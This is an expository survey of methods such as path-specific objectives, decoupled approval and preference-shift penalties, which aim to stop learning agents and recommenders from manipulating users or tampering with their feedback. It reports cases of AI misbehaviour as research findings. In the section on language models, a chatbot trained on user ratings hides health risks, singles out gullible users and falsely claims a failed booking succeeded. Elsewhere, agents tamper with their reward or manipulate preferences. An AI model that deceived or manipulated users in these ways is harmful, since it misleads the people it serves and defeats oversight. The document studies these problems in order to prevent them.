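| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1, and the episode ends | Reward of 1, and the episode ends |
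| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person goes into the river; no reward | No reward |

The designers think barging deserves a penalty of 11, but the agent's reward doesn't include one. An ordinary agent barges, then takes the short path and gets a reward of 10.

An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward using a prediction that the person will stay put. In that calculation, barging and then taking the short path earns nothing, because the person is still on the path. The long path earns 1, so the agent takes it.

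Suppose the agent has a 0.1 chance at each step of acting at random. Occasionally it will knock the person into the river by accident. The next prediction then starts with the person already in the river, so the agent takes the short path and collects 10.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average after the hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
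| Path-specific, no mistakes | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with mistakes | Takes the long path, or the short path after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent earns far less of the given reward than the ordinary agent does. The designers want this because that reward leaves out something they care about. Taking the short path after an accident is also right by their standard, because the accident has already incurred the penalty and taking the long path would only lose another 9. The example does not include rescuing the person.

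### Where the prediction comes from

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to predict the delicate state:

- a policy baseline, which simulates how it would develop if the agent followed a trusted default policy;
- a state baseline, which applies a rule for how it usually changes from its present value;
- a fixed state, which assumes that it keeps its present value.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The state baseline requires only knowledge of how the delicate state tends to change. The fixed-state baseline requires only a record of the state's value and suits variables that change little.

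A variation on the ice-cream example shows how each can mislead. In this version, the person steps off the path unprompted with probability 0.5 each turn, which opens the short path. Waiting does not melt the ice cream and would eventually earn 10. An agent using a fixed state predicts that the person will never move, so it takes the long path at once and earns 1. An agent using a state baseline with the right probability waits. But if the person actually intends to stay, an agent using that same baseline waits for ever, because at each turn it predicts the same chance that the person will leave.

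With a policy baseline, the prediction can include effects of default actions that the agent does not take. Suppose the default policy is to ring a bell until the person moves. The agent then predicts that the path will soon be clear whatever it does. If ringing takes any effort, the agent waits without ringing, and the person stays where they are because they hear no bell. A comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes a similar failure with an agent whose default is to act at random. Nobody would press the shutdown button in response to random actions, so the agent is confident that nobody will press it and never checks.

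None of these errors gives the agent a reason to move the person, because in its calculation barging never clears the path any sooner. But the calculation doesn't always give it a reason not to barge. When the agent expects the person to leave, waiting and barging each take one turn and earn nothing, so they tie. If barging had even a small advantage, such as warming up the agent's motors, the agent would barge.

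### No weight to choose

If the default in the ten-step example is to serve the user throughout, the recommender gets about 38.3 from the predicted opinion whatever it does. Its options then differ only in the deductions for pushing and holding.

| Plan | Actual expected reward | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Serve throughout | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Push in the first step, then serve | 49 | 37.3 |
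| Hold in every step | 20 | 28.3 |

Pushing or holding the opinion always loses 1 and gains nothing, so the recommender serves, and the opinion flips as often as it would have anyway. This holds for every user, because the comparison leaves out the recommender's gain from a flip. The designer doesn't need to choose a penalty weight or find a safe range for it.

The objective also handles two cases in which penalties failed. If the user's opinion flips naturally, the next prediction starts from the new opinion, so the recommender still gains nothing by pushing that opinion to an extreme. If the user asks for an explanation, the recommender gives one, and it has no reason to argue the user back to their old opinion if the explanation changes their mind.

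The agent would also give an explanation that earned only 0.1, no matter how badly it distorted the user's opinion. The objective removes a reason to influence the opinion but doesn't add a reason to protect it, so the objective's safety depends on the stability condition.

In Carey's diagrams, penalising departures from a baseline adds an arrow from the variable to the agent's reward. This completes a path from action through variable to reward, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive over the variable even if it had none before. The agent will then try to keep the variable near the baseline, whereas a path-specific objective lets it drift. Which is better depends on what the designer wants. If people who post political content are driving users towards extremism, and the designer wants the recommender to counteract them, Carey thinks a penalty is more suitable. This assumes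 that the designer can specify what the users' opinions should be.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

Several earlier methods also replace a variable with a prediction when they calculate reward. Farquhar and colleagues show that the methods differ mainly in which variable they replace and where the replacement comes from.

| Proposal | Variable replaced | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored channel | Any chosen variable, such as whether someone presses a shutdown button | Its value after a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
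| Counterfactual reward | The agent's reward function | The function that a safe policy would have led to |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that gives feedback | Its condition after an action drawn separately from the same policy |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | A model trained beforehand |

Taylor's proposal from 2016, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, asks an agent to maximise the utility of an outcome $C$ while ignoring any effect through a channel $B$. If $d$ is the agent's way of choosing actions and $d'$ is an alternative, the alternative scores

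$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim d,\;A'\sim d',\;B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\;C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),\,do(B))}\big[U(C)\big]$$

One action, $A$, determines the channel, and another, $A'$, determines everything else. The agent's way of choosing, $d$, is optimal if no alternative scores higher while the channel still responds to $d$. The default is therefore the agent's own behaviour, so the definition is circular.

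The post gives the example of an agent that can either shut down or make ten paperclips, and making ten causes people to press its shutdown button. The agent can also press the button itself, or destroy the button and make nine paperclips. If nobody presses the button, the agent earns 1 for each paperclip. If someone does, shutting down at once earns 10 and making paperclips earns nothing. An agent that always makes paperclips would earn more by shutting down, because the button is always pressed, while one that always shuts down would earn more by making paperclips, because the button is never pressed. The only solution is to do each half the time, which gives both options the same expected reward. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by requiring that the prediction not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning.

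Ignoring a channel can also mean ignoring evidence about it. A comment on Taylor's post describes an agent that sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses a button if the coin landed heads, and the agent earns reward for a paperclip if the button is pressed and for a staple if it isn't. The agent should therefore make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But it calculates its reward as if the button depended on a separate, imaginary toss, so it ignores the coin it saw and always makes whichever item is worth more. The predictions of Farquhar and colleagues start from the state the agent has observed, so they could take into account a coin that had already landed.

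*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* uses a separate default policy but conditions on the channel instead of setting it by hand. A commenter points out that the agent can exploit this by entering a lottery and arranging for someone to press the button if it loses. An unpressed button is then evidence of a win, so conditioning on it makes the lottery look excellent. Setting the button by hand closes the loophole because the button's state then provides no evidence about the lottery.

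For counterfactual rewards, the delicate variable is the agent's own reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, Everitt and colleagues define the safe policy as going to the user and staying there. The agent has learned how the user makes corrections, so it can predict that under this policy the user would have changed the function to reward diamonds. It therefore collects diamonds, and would gain nothing by rewriting the actual function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment alone determine what the agent learns. If the process lacks this property, an agent may accept less reward under every reward function it considers possible in order to push its learning in a convenient direction. But a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly let the agent influence it, so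 the designers must settle a great deal in advance.

Decoupled approval is a training method for agents that can corrupt the feedback they learn from. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

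Suppose the supervisor scores honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to any score the agent receives in that step. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that tampers with probability $p$ receives an average score of $1+10p$ when it asks about work and $10p$ when it asks about tampering. Work scores 1 more whatever $p$ is, so the agent learns to work.

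Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update to the policy is the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback. The corruption $c$ depends on the action taken, while the update concerns the query $k$. Because the agent draws them independently, the corruption contributes

$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. The second factor is the average push towards whichever query the agent happened to draw, and these pushes cancel out. In a simulated 3D environment, standard agents tampered and decoupled ones did not. The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to every query. An agent that could raise the score only for questions about tampering would still learn to tamper.

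The frozen preference model from *Agent Incentives* applies the idea to recommenders. The agent earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. It still has an incentive to show posts the user would like, but changing the user no longer helps. The model must predict what the original user would click on, so its training data should not include the effects of earlier posts. One way to do this is to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

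A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* gives an example in which an agent shows a user up to five posts, and the user leaves after the first one they don't click. They click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click a first panda post with probability 0.4, but after reading it they click every later panda post. Five panda posts earn 2 expected clicks and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. With the user's original tastes held fixed, the panda posts appear to earn only about 0.66, so the agent shows cats. Another comment there warns that training on only one post per user would leave much less data and could make the recommendations much worse.

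### What experiments cannot measure

A path-specific objective depends on what would happen if the agent took one action but the delicate state developed as though it had taken another. Nobody can observe the results of both actions at once. Carey illustrates the general problem with a sprinkler and a lawn. To simplify the figures, suppose that watered lawns are healthy 90% of the time and unwatered ones 10% of the time. This could be because 90% of lawns are healthy only with water and the rest only without it, or because 80% are healthy only with water, 10% are always healthy and 10% never are. No experiment with the sprinkler could distinguish the two cases. But if a watered lawn is healthy, the chance that it would also have been healthy without water is zero in the first case and one in nine in the second.

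If the agent's action affects only the next step, one can still estimate the objective from experiments. One can measure how the delicate state responds to the default action, measure the reward for each combination of action and delicate state, and combine the two. This assumes, as usual, that the variables' random inputs are independent.

Over several steps, one variable can affect the reward both through a route that should count and through one that should not. Suppose a post affects how long a user stays on the site today. The objective should count the direct effect of the visit's length on tomorrow's clicks, but not its effect through tomorrow's opinion. The calculation therefore needs the length that results from the post for the direct effect, and the length that results from the default for the effect through opinion. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific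 Effects*, worked out when experiments can measure effects along chosen routes. Farquhar and colleagues explain that such measurement is impossible when a variable like the length of the visit has one route to the reward that counts and another that doesn't.

In an invented example, half of all users stay late after a certain post, and half stay late after the default post. Staying late flips a user's opinion, and the recommender earns 1 if a user both stays late and has a flipped opinion. The agent must evaluate the post as if each user's opinion developed as it would under the default, so it needs the share of users who would stay late whichever post they saw. That share is 0.5 if the same people stay late in both cases, 0 if different people do, and 0.25 if staying late after one post is independent of staying late after the other. No experiment can distinguish these possibilities, because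 no user can go through the same day once with each post.

Statisticians call a variable like this a "recanting witness". *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of such effects that avoids combining imagined situations, so future randomised trials can test its claims. Its results closely match those of the older theory except when there is a recanting witness, as there is here.

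The designer of a simulator settles the question by assumption, by writing a rule for every variable. One can then run the simulator twice with the same random events, once with each action, and copy the delicate state from one run into the other. Farquhar and colleagues also mention assuming that the outcomes under different actions are independent, which would give 0.25 in the example. Either way, the answer is right for the simulator but may not be right for real users, because two simulators could match every experiment ever run on real users and still give different answers.

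Farquhar and colleagues note that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it does not depend on the agent's action. This assumes the agent's model correctly separates the delicate variable from everything else. *Counterfactual control incentives* describes a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents to make them buy expensive weapons. Losing to someone with a flashy mace makes players overrate maces but also teaches them how to use one. The designers want the matching algorithm to ignore the change in how players rate weapons, but its data include no players who learned to use a mace without also overrating it.

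Two models fit those data equally well. In one, players buy the mace because they overrate it, and holding their ratings fixed removes the algorithm's incentive to choose mace-wielding opponents. In the other, they buy it because they have learned to use it, so the algorithm keeps choosing those opponents even when ratings are held fixed. More data might eventually include someone who learned to use the mace without overrating it, but that person could be very unusual, such as an artist who bought it for its looks. The algorithm would then choose every player's opponents based on that one person's behaviour.

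## What experiments show, and why influence can remain without an incentive

A simulator can repeat a user's day with different posts. Researchers have used simulated users to test path-specific objectives, which leave out the reward an agent gains through a chosen variable. Users' preferences changed less than under ordinary training, but they still changed, even though the recommender no longer had an incentive to change them.

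### Recommenders that gain from predictable users

Krueger and colleagues built the simulation behind these tests. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top of the page. The user then clicks on an article according to their interests. Seeing the top article always makes that type of user more interested in its topic. It also raises or lowers their loyalty, depending on how much the article interests them. Loyalty determines how often users of that type come back.

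The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the current click, so its training does not reward it for influencing future users. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many copies of a system learn in parallel and a second procedure periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. They ran 20 recommenders and compared their accuracy every ten steps. A recommender with predictable users scores well, so the procedure favours whatever made those users predictable. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%.

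In a simpler test that isolates the cause, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that learns only from present reward should always defect, and under ordinary training agents nearly always did. Under population-based training they often learned to cooperate, because copies that had been cooperating were earning more when the training procedure compared them. So even if a designer makes an agent learn only from present reward, the procedure that selects among agents can still produce far-sighted behaviour.

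Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its last action goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in some small populations. It did not work well in the recommender simulation, and Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons. First, the learners eventually return to environments they have already influenced, so the incentive is weakened but not removed. Second, the environments diverge, so the users a recommender meets next are a poor guide to how its present users would have developed without it.

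### Testing a path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They ran it for 2,000 steps and repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the view that a recommender may win loyalty through good service but should not try to shape tastes. The path-specific calculation replaced the score in the periodic comparison. Each recommender now received the score it would have earned if its users' preferences had followed a prediction. They tried three predictions:

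- preferences stay at their starting values;
- preferences develop as they would under random recommendations;
- each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more favoured at every step.

All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the second did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed as much as before, as intended. Training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked better at first because the constant moves slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted more in the end.

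Even random recommendations caused some drift, because every article in this simulation increases interest in its topic. A random recommender shows each of the ten topics a tenth of the time, while one that has identified a user's favourite may show it at nearly every visit. An accurate recommender therefore strengthens existing tastes faster than a poor one, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

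The test measures the distance between users' starting preferences and their current ones, so a recommender that froze everyone's preferences would get a perfect score. The result is still informative, because the path-specific recommenders had no incentive to freeze preferences and the drift slowed anyway. But we can't tell from it whether the remaining drift was harmful. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not know what desirable behaviour would be for users' preferences, so they could not score the recommenders against a hidden penalty as they did in the ice-cream example.

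### Estimating and penalising the shift

A path-specific objective does not address preference drift that the recommender has no incentive to cause. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to address drift whatever its cause. Before releasing a recommender, designers would forecast how it would shift its users' preferences and train it to avoid shifts they do not trust.

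Designers can observe what users choose but not what they prefer. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume that a user is more likely to pick an item the better it matches their current preferences. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users picked. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and training adjusts these estimates until they predict actual choices well under this assumption. To forecast a new recommender's effect, they use the network to simulate a user's choice from the items the recommender offers, add that choice to the history and repeat.

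Carroll and colleagues then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", which they define as changes they trust not to be particularly problematic. They use two. In the first, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, which they call natural preference shifts, preferences develop as they would under random recommendations. This is a practical substitute for their ideal comparison, which is how preferences would develop in a person who could see and take in everything available. They expect the method to penalise some harmless recommenders, because any list of safe shifts is likely to be incomplete.

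Write $r(u)$ for how well the items users pick suit preferences $u$. The distance between actual preferences $u_t$ and safe ones is $r(u_t)-r(u_t^{\text{safe}})$. It is large when users enjoy what they pick only because their tastes have changed. With $u_0$ for the starting preferences and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for those under random recommendations, the recommender maximises

$$r(u_t)+\nu_1\,r(u_0)+\nu_2\,r(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

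Carroll and colleagues set both weights to 1. Dividing the sum by 3 shows that this is the same as maximising $r(u_t)$ minus a third of each distance.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Users are more predictable when their preferences are near either of two points on the circle, so a recommender gains by moving their preferences there. The table gives the total scores of recommenders that learned directly from these users.

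| Recommender | Fit to current preferences | Fit to starting preferences | Fit to preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender kept users engaged with items their earlier selves would not have wanted, and the short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. The penalty largely corrected this in the long-term recommender but reduced its engagement by about 30%, a loss Carroll and colleagues call slight. A designer should expect some loss, because part of the original engagement came from changing what users wanted.

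In practice a designer would have to train the recommender on the learned model of users. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the penalised long-term recommender did almost as well on the original simulated users, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The model overestimated the fit to starting preferences of the unpenalised recommender from the table, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly. Carey suggests that such a model could also supply the predictions that a path-specific objective needs.

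The term for starting preferences brings back the incentive to freeze them. Carroll and colleagues warn that optimising for this term alone would produce a system that tries to keep preferences static, and they include the second standard partly to guard against that. The experiment can't show whether this safeguard is enough, because no friends or outside events act on the simulated users, so a penalised recommender has no such influence to obstruct.

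Both simulations are early work with very simple models of users, and the researchers deliberately set them up so that the recommender would gain by changing people. The results show that the two methods can reduce that effect where it exists, but they don't show how large it is on a real platform.

### Language models trained on user feedback

The same problem can arise when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who go ahead enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went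 ahead. The user's decision was a means to better ratings, just as the hardened opinion was a means to clicks.

In another setting, only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from cues such as background information suggesting they were gullible, and behaved properly with the rest.

Williams and colleagues tried two common remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, but it did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In one of these, where a booking tool fails without the user seeing it, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that the booking had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Soares and colleagues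 feared this kind of result from penalising particular methods, because the agent still gains by finding a method the penalty misses.

The paper mentions path-specific objectives and penalties on preference shifts but tests neither, and calls it unclear whether any such approach is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of either on a language model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study language models that compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. It measures how often models use manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, but it covers evaluation, not training. To apply a path-specific objective to a chatbot, a designer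 would have to predict how a user would rate each reply if the reply had left their opinions on their default course, and there is no obvious source for those predictions.

The most similar method is *MONA* (2025), which trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how much each action improves future prospects. The agent gains nothing from a plan whose rewards come only later, unless the overseer approves of the steps. This blocks multi-step strategies but does not protect any particular variable. It would not be enough by itself in the ten-step example. In the current step alone, serving a mild user earns 3.2 on average and pushing earns 4, so the agent still pushes unless the overseer's judgement makes up the difference of 0.8. The paper accepts this limit and aims to replace manipulation over many steps with manipulation within a single step, which it predicts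 will be easier to address.

### Stability

The simulated recommenders went on changing preferences because the preferences were not stable. A variable is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They also draw on computer security, where making people type a long phrase before they delete their work prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder, while a password stops both. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are safe from accidents but not from deliberate attack.

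Adding one action to the ten-step example shows what happens when a variable isn't stable. Suppose that, while the opinion is still mild, the recommender can show a sensational post that earns 0.1 extra and flips the opinion at once. To a path-specific agent, the post is worth 0.1 more than serving, so the agent shows it in the first step. Every user's opinion then flips, compared with 65% under the default.

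The agent would do this even if a flip made the user worth 6 less per step. The flip would reduce its real reward by about 35 over the ten steps, so an ordinary agent would avoid the post. The path-specific agent ignores this loss just as it ignores a gain. A path-specific objective therefore also removes any protection that a variable gets from the agent's own interest.

A penalty on departures from the default does deter the post. If a user is still mild with $n$ steps left, showing the post changes the agent's total by

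$$0.1+(2-\lambda)\big(0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^n\big)$$

With ten steps left, this is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.02. In the last step the sum in brackets is 0.9, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 2.11. A penalty above that deters the post at every step. It would also deter an honest explanation that earned 0.1 extra and changed the user's mind, because the penalty depends on how far the opinion moves, not on why.

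A designer choosing between these methods would like to know whether opinions are stable. No finite set of tests can prove that a variable is stable, though a single harmful accident can prove that it isn't. By definition, some behaviour can harm a manipulable variable, and an agent might happen on that behaviour while pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability as a matter of degree that depends on the facts of each case. They find it more plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures. They put political views in the second group because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

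They also describe how political views might fail the test. If the content a user finds most interesting is also the content most likely to radicalise them, a recommender designed only to interest the user will radicalise them anyway. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's 2021 post similarly notes that if every post available to the recommender changes opinions, it will change opinions whichever post it chooses.

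### Swords, maces and shared information

Armstrong and Gorman's mobile game example shows why an agent's behaviour can look aimed at a variable that its objective ignores. In the first version, the method works. A plain longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom are equally good, and new players know this. A player who loses to someone with the flashy sword comes to overrate it and pays more to own one. Suppose, to add figures, that the longsword sells for 5 and the flashy sword for 20. An ordinary matching algorithm chooses an opponent with the flashy sword. An algorithm that holds players' ratings of the swords at their original values predicts that the player will buy the longsword for 5 after either match, so it has no reason to choose or avoid an opponent with the flashy sword.

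The method can fail if a mace replaces the flashy sword, because players who lose also learn how to use the mace. If the algorithm's model attributes the purchase of 20 to that skill, holding the rating fixed makes no difference.

Armstrong and Gorman trace this to mutual information, meaning that knowing one variable helps you predict the other. They expect the problem to be common because whatever is typical of manipulated players will also be typical of players who spend a lot. Holding one variable fixed may weaken that association but will not usually remove it.

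Whether this is a fault in the objective depends on why players buy maces. If they buy them because they overrate them, the algorithm has the wrong model, and a better one would remove the incentive. If they buy them because they have learned to use them, the algorithm is doing what its designers allowed, because they never told it to ignore skill. The inflated ratings are then a side effect, and the problem is that ratings are unstable. A designer could test which explanation is right by telling some players that a mace is no better than a sword, then letting them practise with one. This would produce ordinary players with the skill but not the inflated rating, so the algorithm would not have to rely on rare and unusual people.

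The paper that Armstrong and Gorman criticised, now titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), originally used the term "control incentive". One of its authors replied that an agent without such an incentive may still influence the variable, especially when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. The authors renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. A commenter argued that the danger was greater, because an agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable. The author who had replied agreed that there might be subtleties there.

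Another commenter proposed treating the player's skill as delicate too, so that the algorithm would hold both skill and ratings fixed. This removes the second route, but other variables may carry the same information, and each one the designer also treats as delicate leaves the algorithm less able to increase purchases. The commenter pointed out that if the designer does not want the algorithm to influence purchases at all, choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

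### Impact incentives

Carey defines a wider concept that covers side effects as well. An agent has an impact incentive over a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves it away from where a baseline policy $\pi'$ would have left it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi},W^{\pi'})\big]>c$$

Here $W^{\pi}$ is the value of the variable under policy $\pi$, $\delta$ measures the distance between two values, and $c$ is a threshold above zero. The definition depends only on whether pursuing the objective optimally moves the variable, not on why it moves.

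In the ten-step example with the sensational post, the path-specific agent has no instrumental control incentive over the opinion, but it has an impact incentive. Let the distance be 1 if the final opinion differs from the one serving would have produced, and 0 otherwise. Under the agent's best policy no user stays mild, whereas 35% would have stayed mild under serving, so the expected distance is 0.35. Without the post, the best policy is to serve throughout, so the distance is zero.

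In the diagram, an instrumental control incentive requires a path from the action through the variable to the reward. An impact incentive is possible whenever the action can affect both the variable and the reward, even along separate paths. Nearly every recommender meets the second condition, since the posts it shows affect both opinions and clicks. The diagram can therefore rule out manipulation in many cases where it cannot rule out influence.

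Influence is easier to measure, however. Carey points out that a penalty on impact can compare the overall distribution of a variable under two policies, rather than what would happen to the same person under each. A platform can measure both distributions by randomly assigning users to the two policies. Such an experiment cannot in general measure the value of a path-specific objective over several steps.

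A designer could combine the methods by counting clicks as if the opinion followed its default course, then subtracting a penalty for real departures from that course. In the ten-step example, counting clicks this way already removes the gain from a flip, so a penalty of only about 0.11 deters the sensational post at every step. But the penalty also gives the recommender a reason to control the opinion again. Above about 0.16, it again argues users back to their old views after giving them an explanation they asked for. The combination therefore needs a much smaller penalty than before, but only the narrow range between about 0.11 and 0.16 avoids both faults.

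### How far do political opinions move?

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how easily AI systems can change political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade someone. On British policy questions, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI system can supply quickly. When the researchers limited the system to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

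Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people who used a chatbot over eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise contrasts strong study results with a lack of evidence of such persuasion elsewhere.

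In both experiments, the researchers set the system to change people's minds. The results are therefore evidence about whether opinions can be manipulated, which depends heavily on whether the user takes part in an open argument. Stability concerns what happens to opinions when a system has a different objective. The weak effect of covert persuasion is mildly reassuring, since we might expect a side effect to be smaller than a deliberate one. But a recommender can show people political material every day without waiting for them to raise the subject.

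Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X is more relevant to the question, though it can't show whether the shift in political views was manipulation or a side effect. The shift was more than three times as large as the covert chatbot's effect, but the two studies measured different opinions in different ways. This suggests that views on some political questions are less stable than Farquhar and colleagues' hypothesis implies.

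An average can also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable users. An average shift of 1 percentage point could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to change their answer, or that 2% of users were vulnerable and half of them changed their minds while nobody else did. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the model learned to single out vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of all users.

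## Which changes in a person's preferences should be allowed

Preferences are harder to protect than objects such as vases, because people use their preferences to judge what an agent has done. Breaking a vase doesn't change what its owner thinks of broken vases. But a system that changes what someone wants may also change whether they mind the change, so a designer who asks for the person's verdict has to decide which version of the person to ask.

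*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant has to override either her earlier request or her current one. It might also learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. If it acted on this, Alice would end up truly satisfied, although the outcome might have horrified her at the start.

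### A decision process in which the reward changes

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects the person's judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, and two such functions may score the same event differently.

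The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The model then does not determine what the system should do, so the designer has to add an objective $U(\xi)$, which scores a whole course of events $\xi$. In choosing that objective, the designer also chooses whose judgements count.

A designer who treats the person's cognitive state as part of the world still has to choose which preferences to judge by. The ten-step example treated the user's opinion this way and scored each step by what the user would click on at that moment, which was already a choice to judge by current preferences.

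### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each step at −100 if he is left alone and 100 if he is shown them. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. The totals over ten steps, starting from his natural state, are as follows.

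| Plan | Scored by Bob's preferences at each step | Scored by his natural preferences | Scored by his converted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always show him the theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Scoring each step by the preferences Bob holds at that step rewards converting him if the interaction lasts at least three steps. Converting him loses the system 100 in the first step and gains it 100 in every later one. Over two steps this totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. They argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time come close to it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

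A defender of real-time reward might say that the example gives Bob the wrong scores, because if he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the number of steps he would spend as one. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new outlook, and the two versions of Bob would keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other's.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of the person dislikes. Suppose a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but the influenced version scores everything higher, so the system earns more by keeping the person in that state. Adding scores from different versions of a person assumes that the scores are on the same scale, which nothing in the example justifies.

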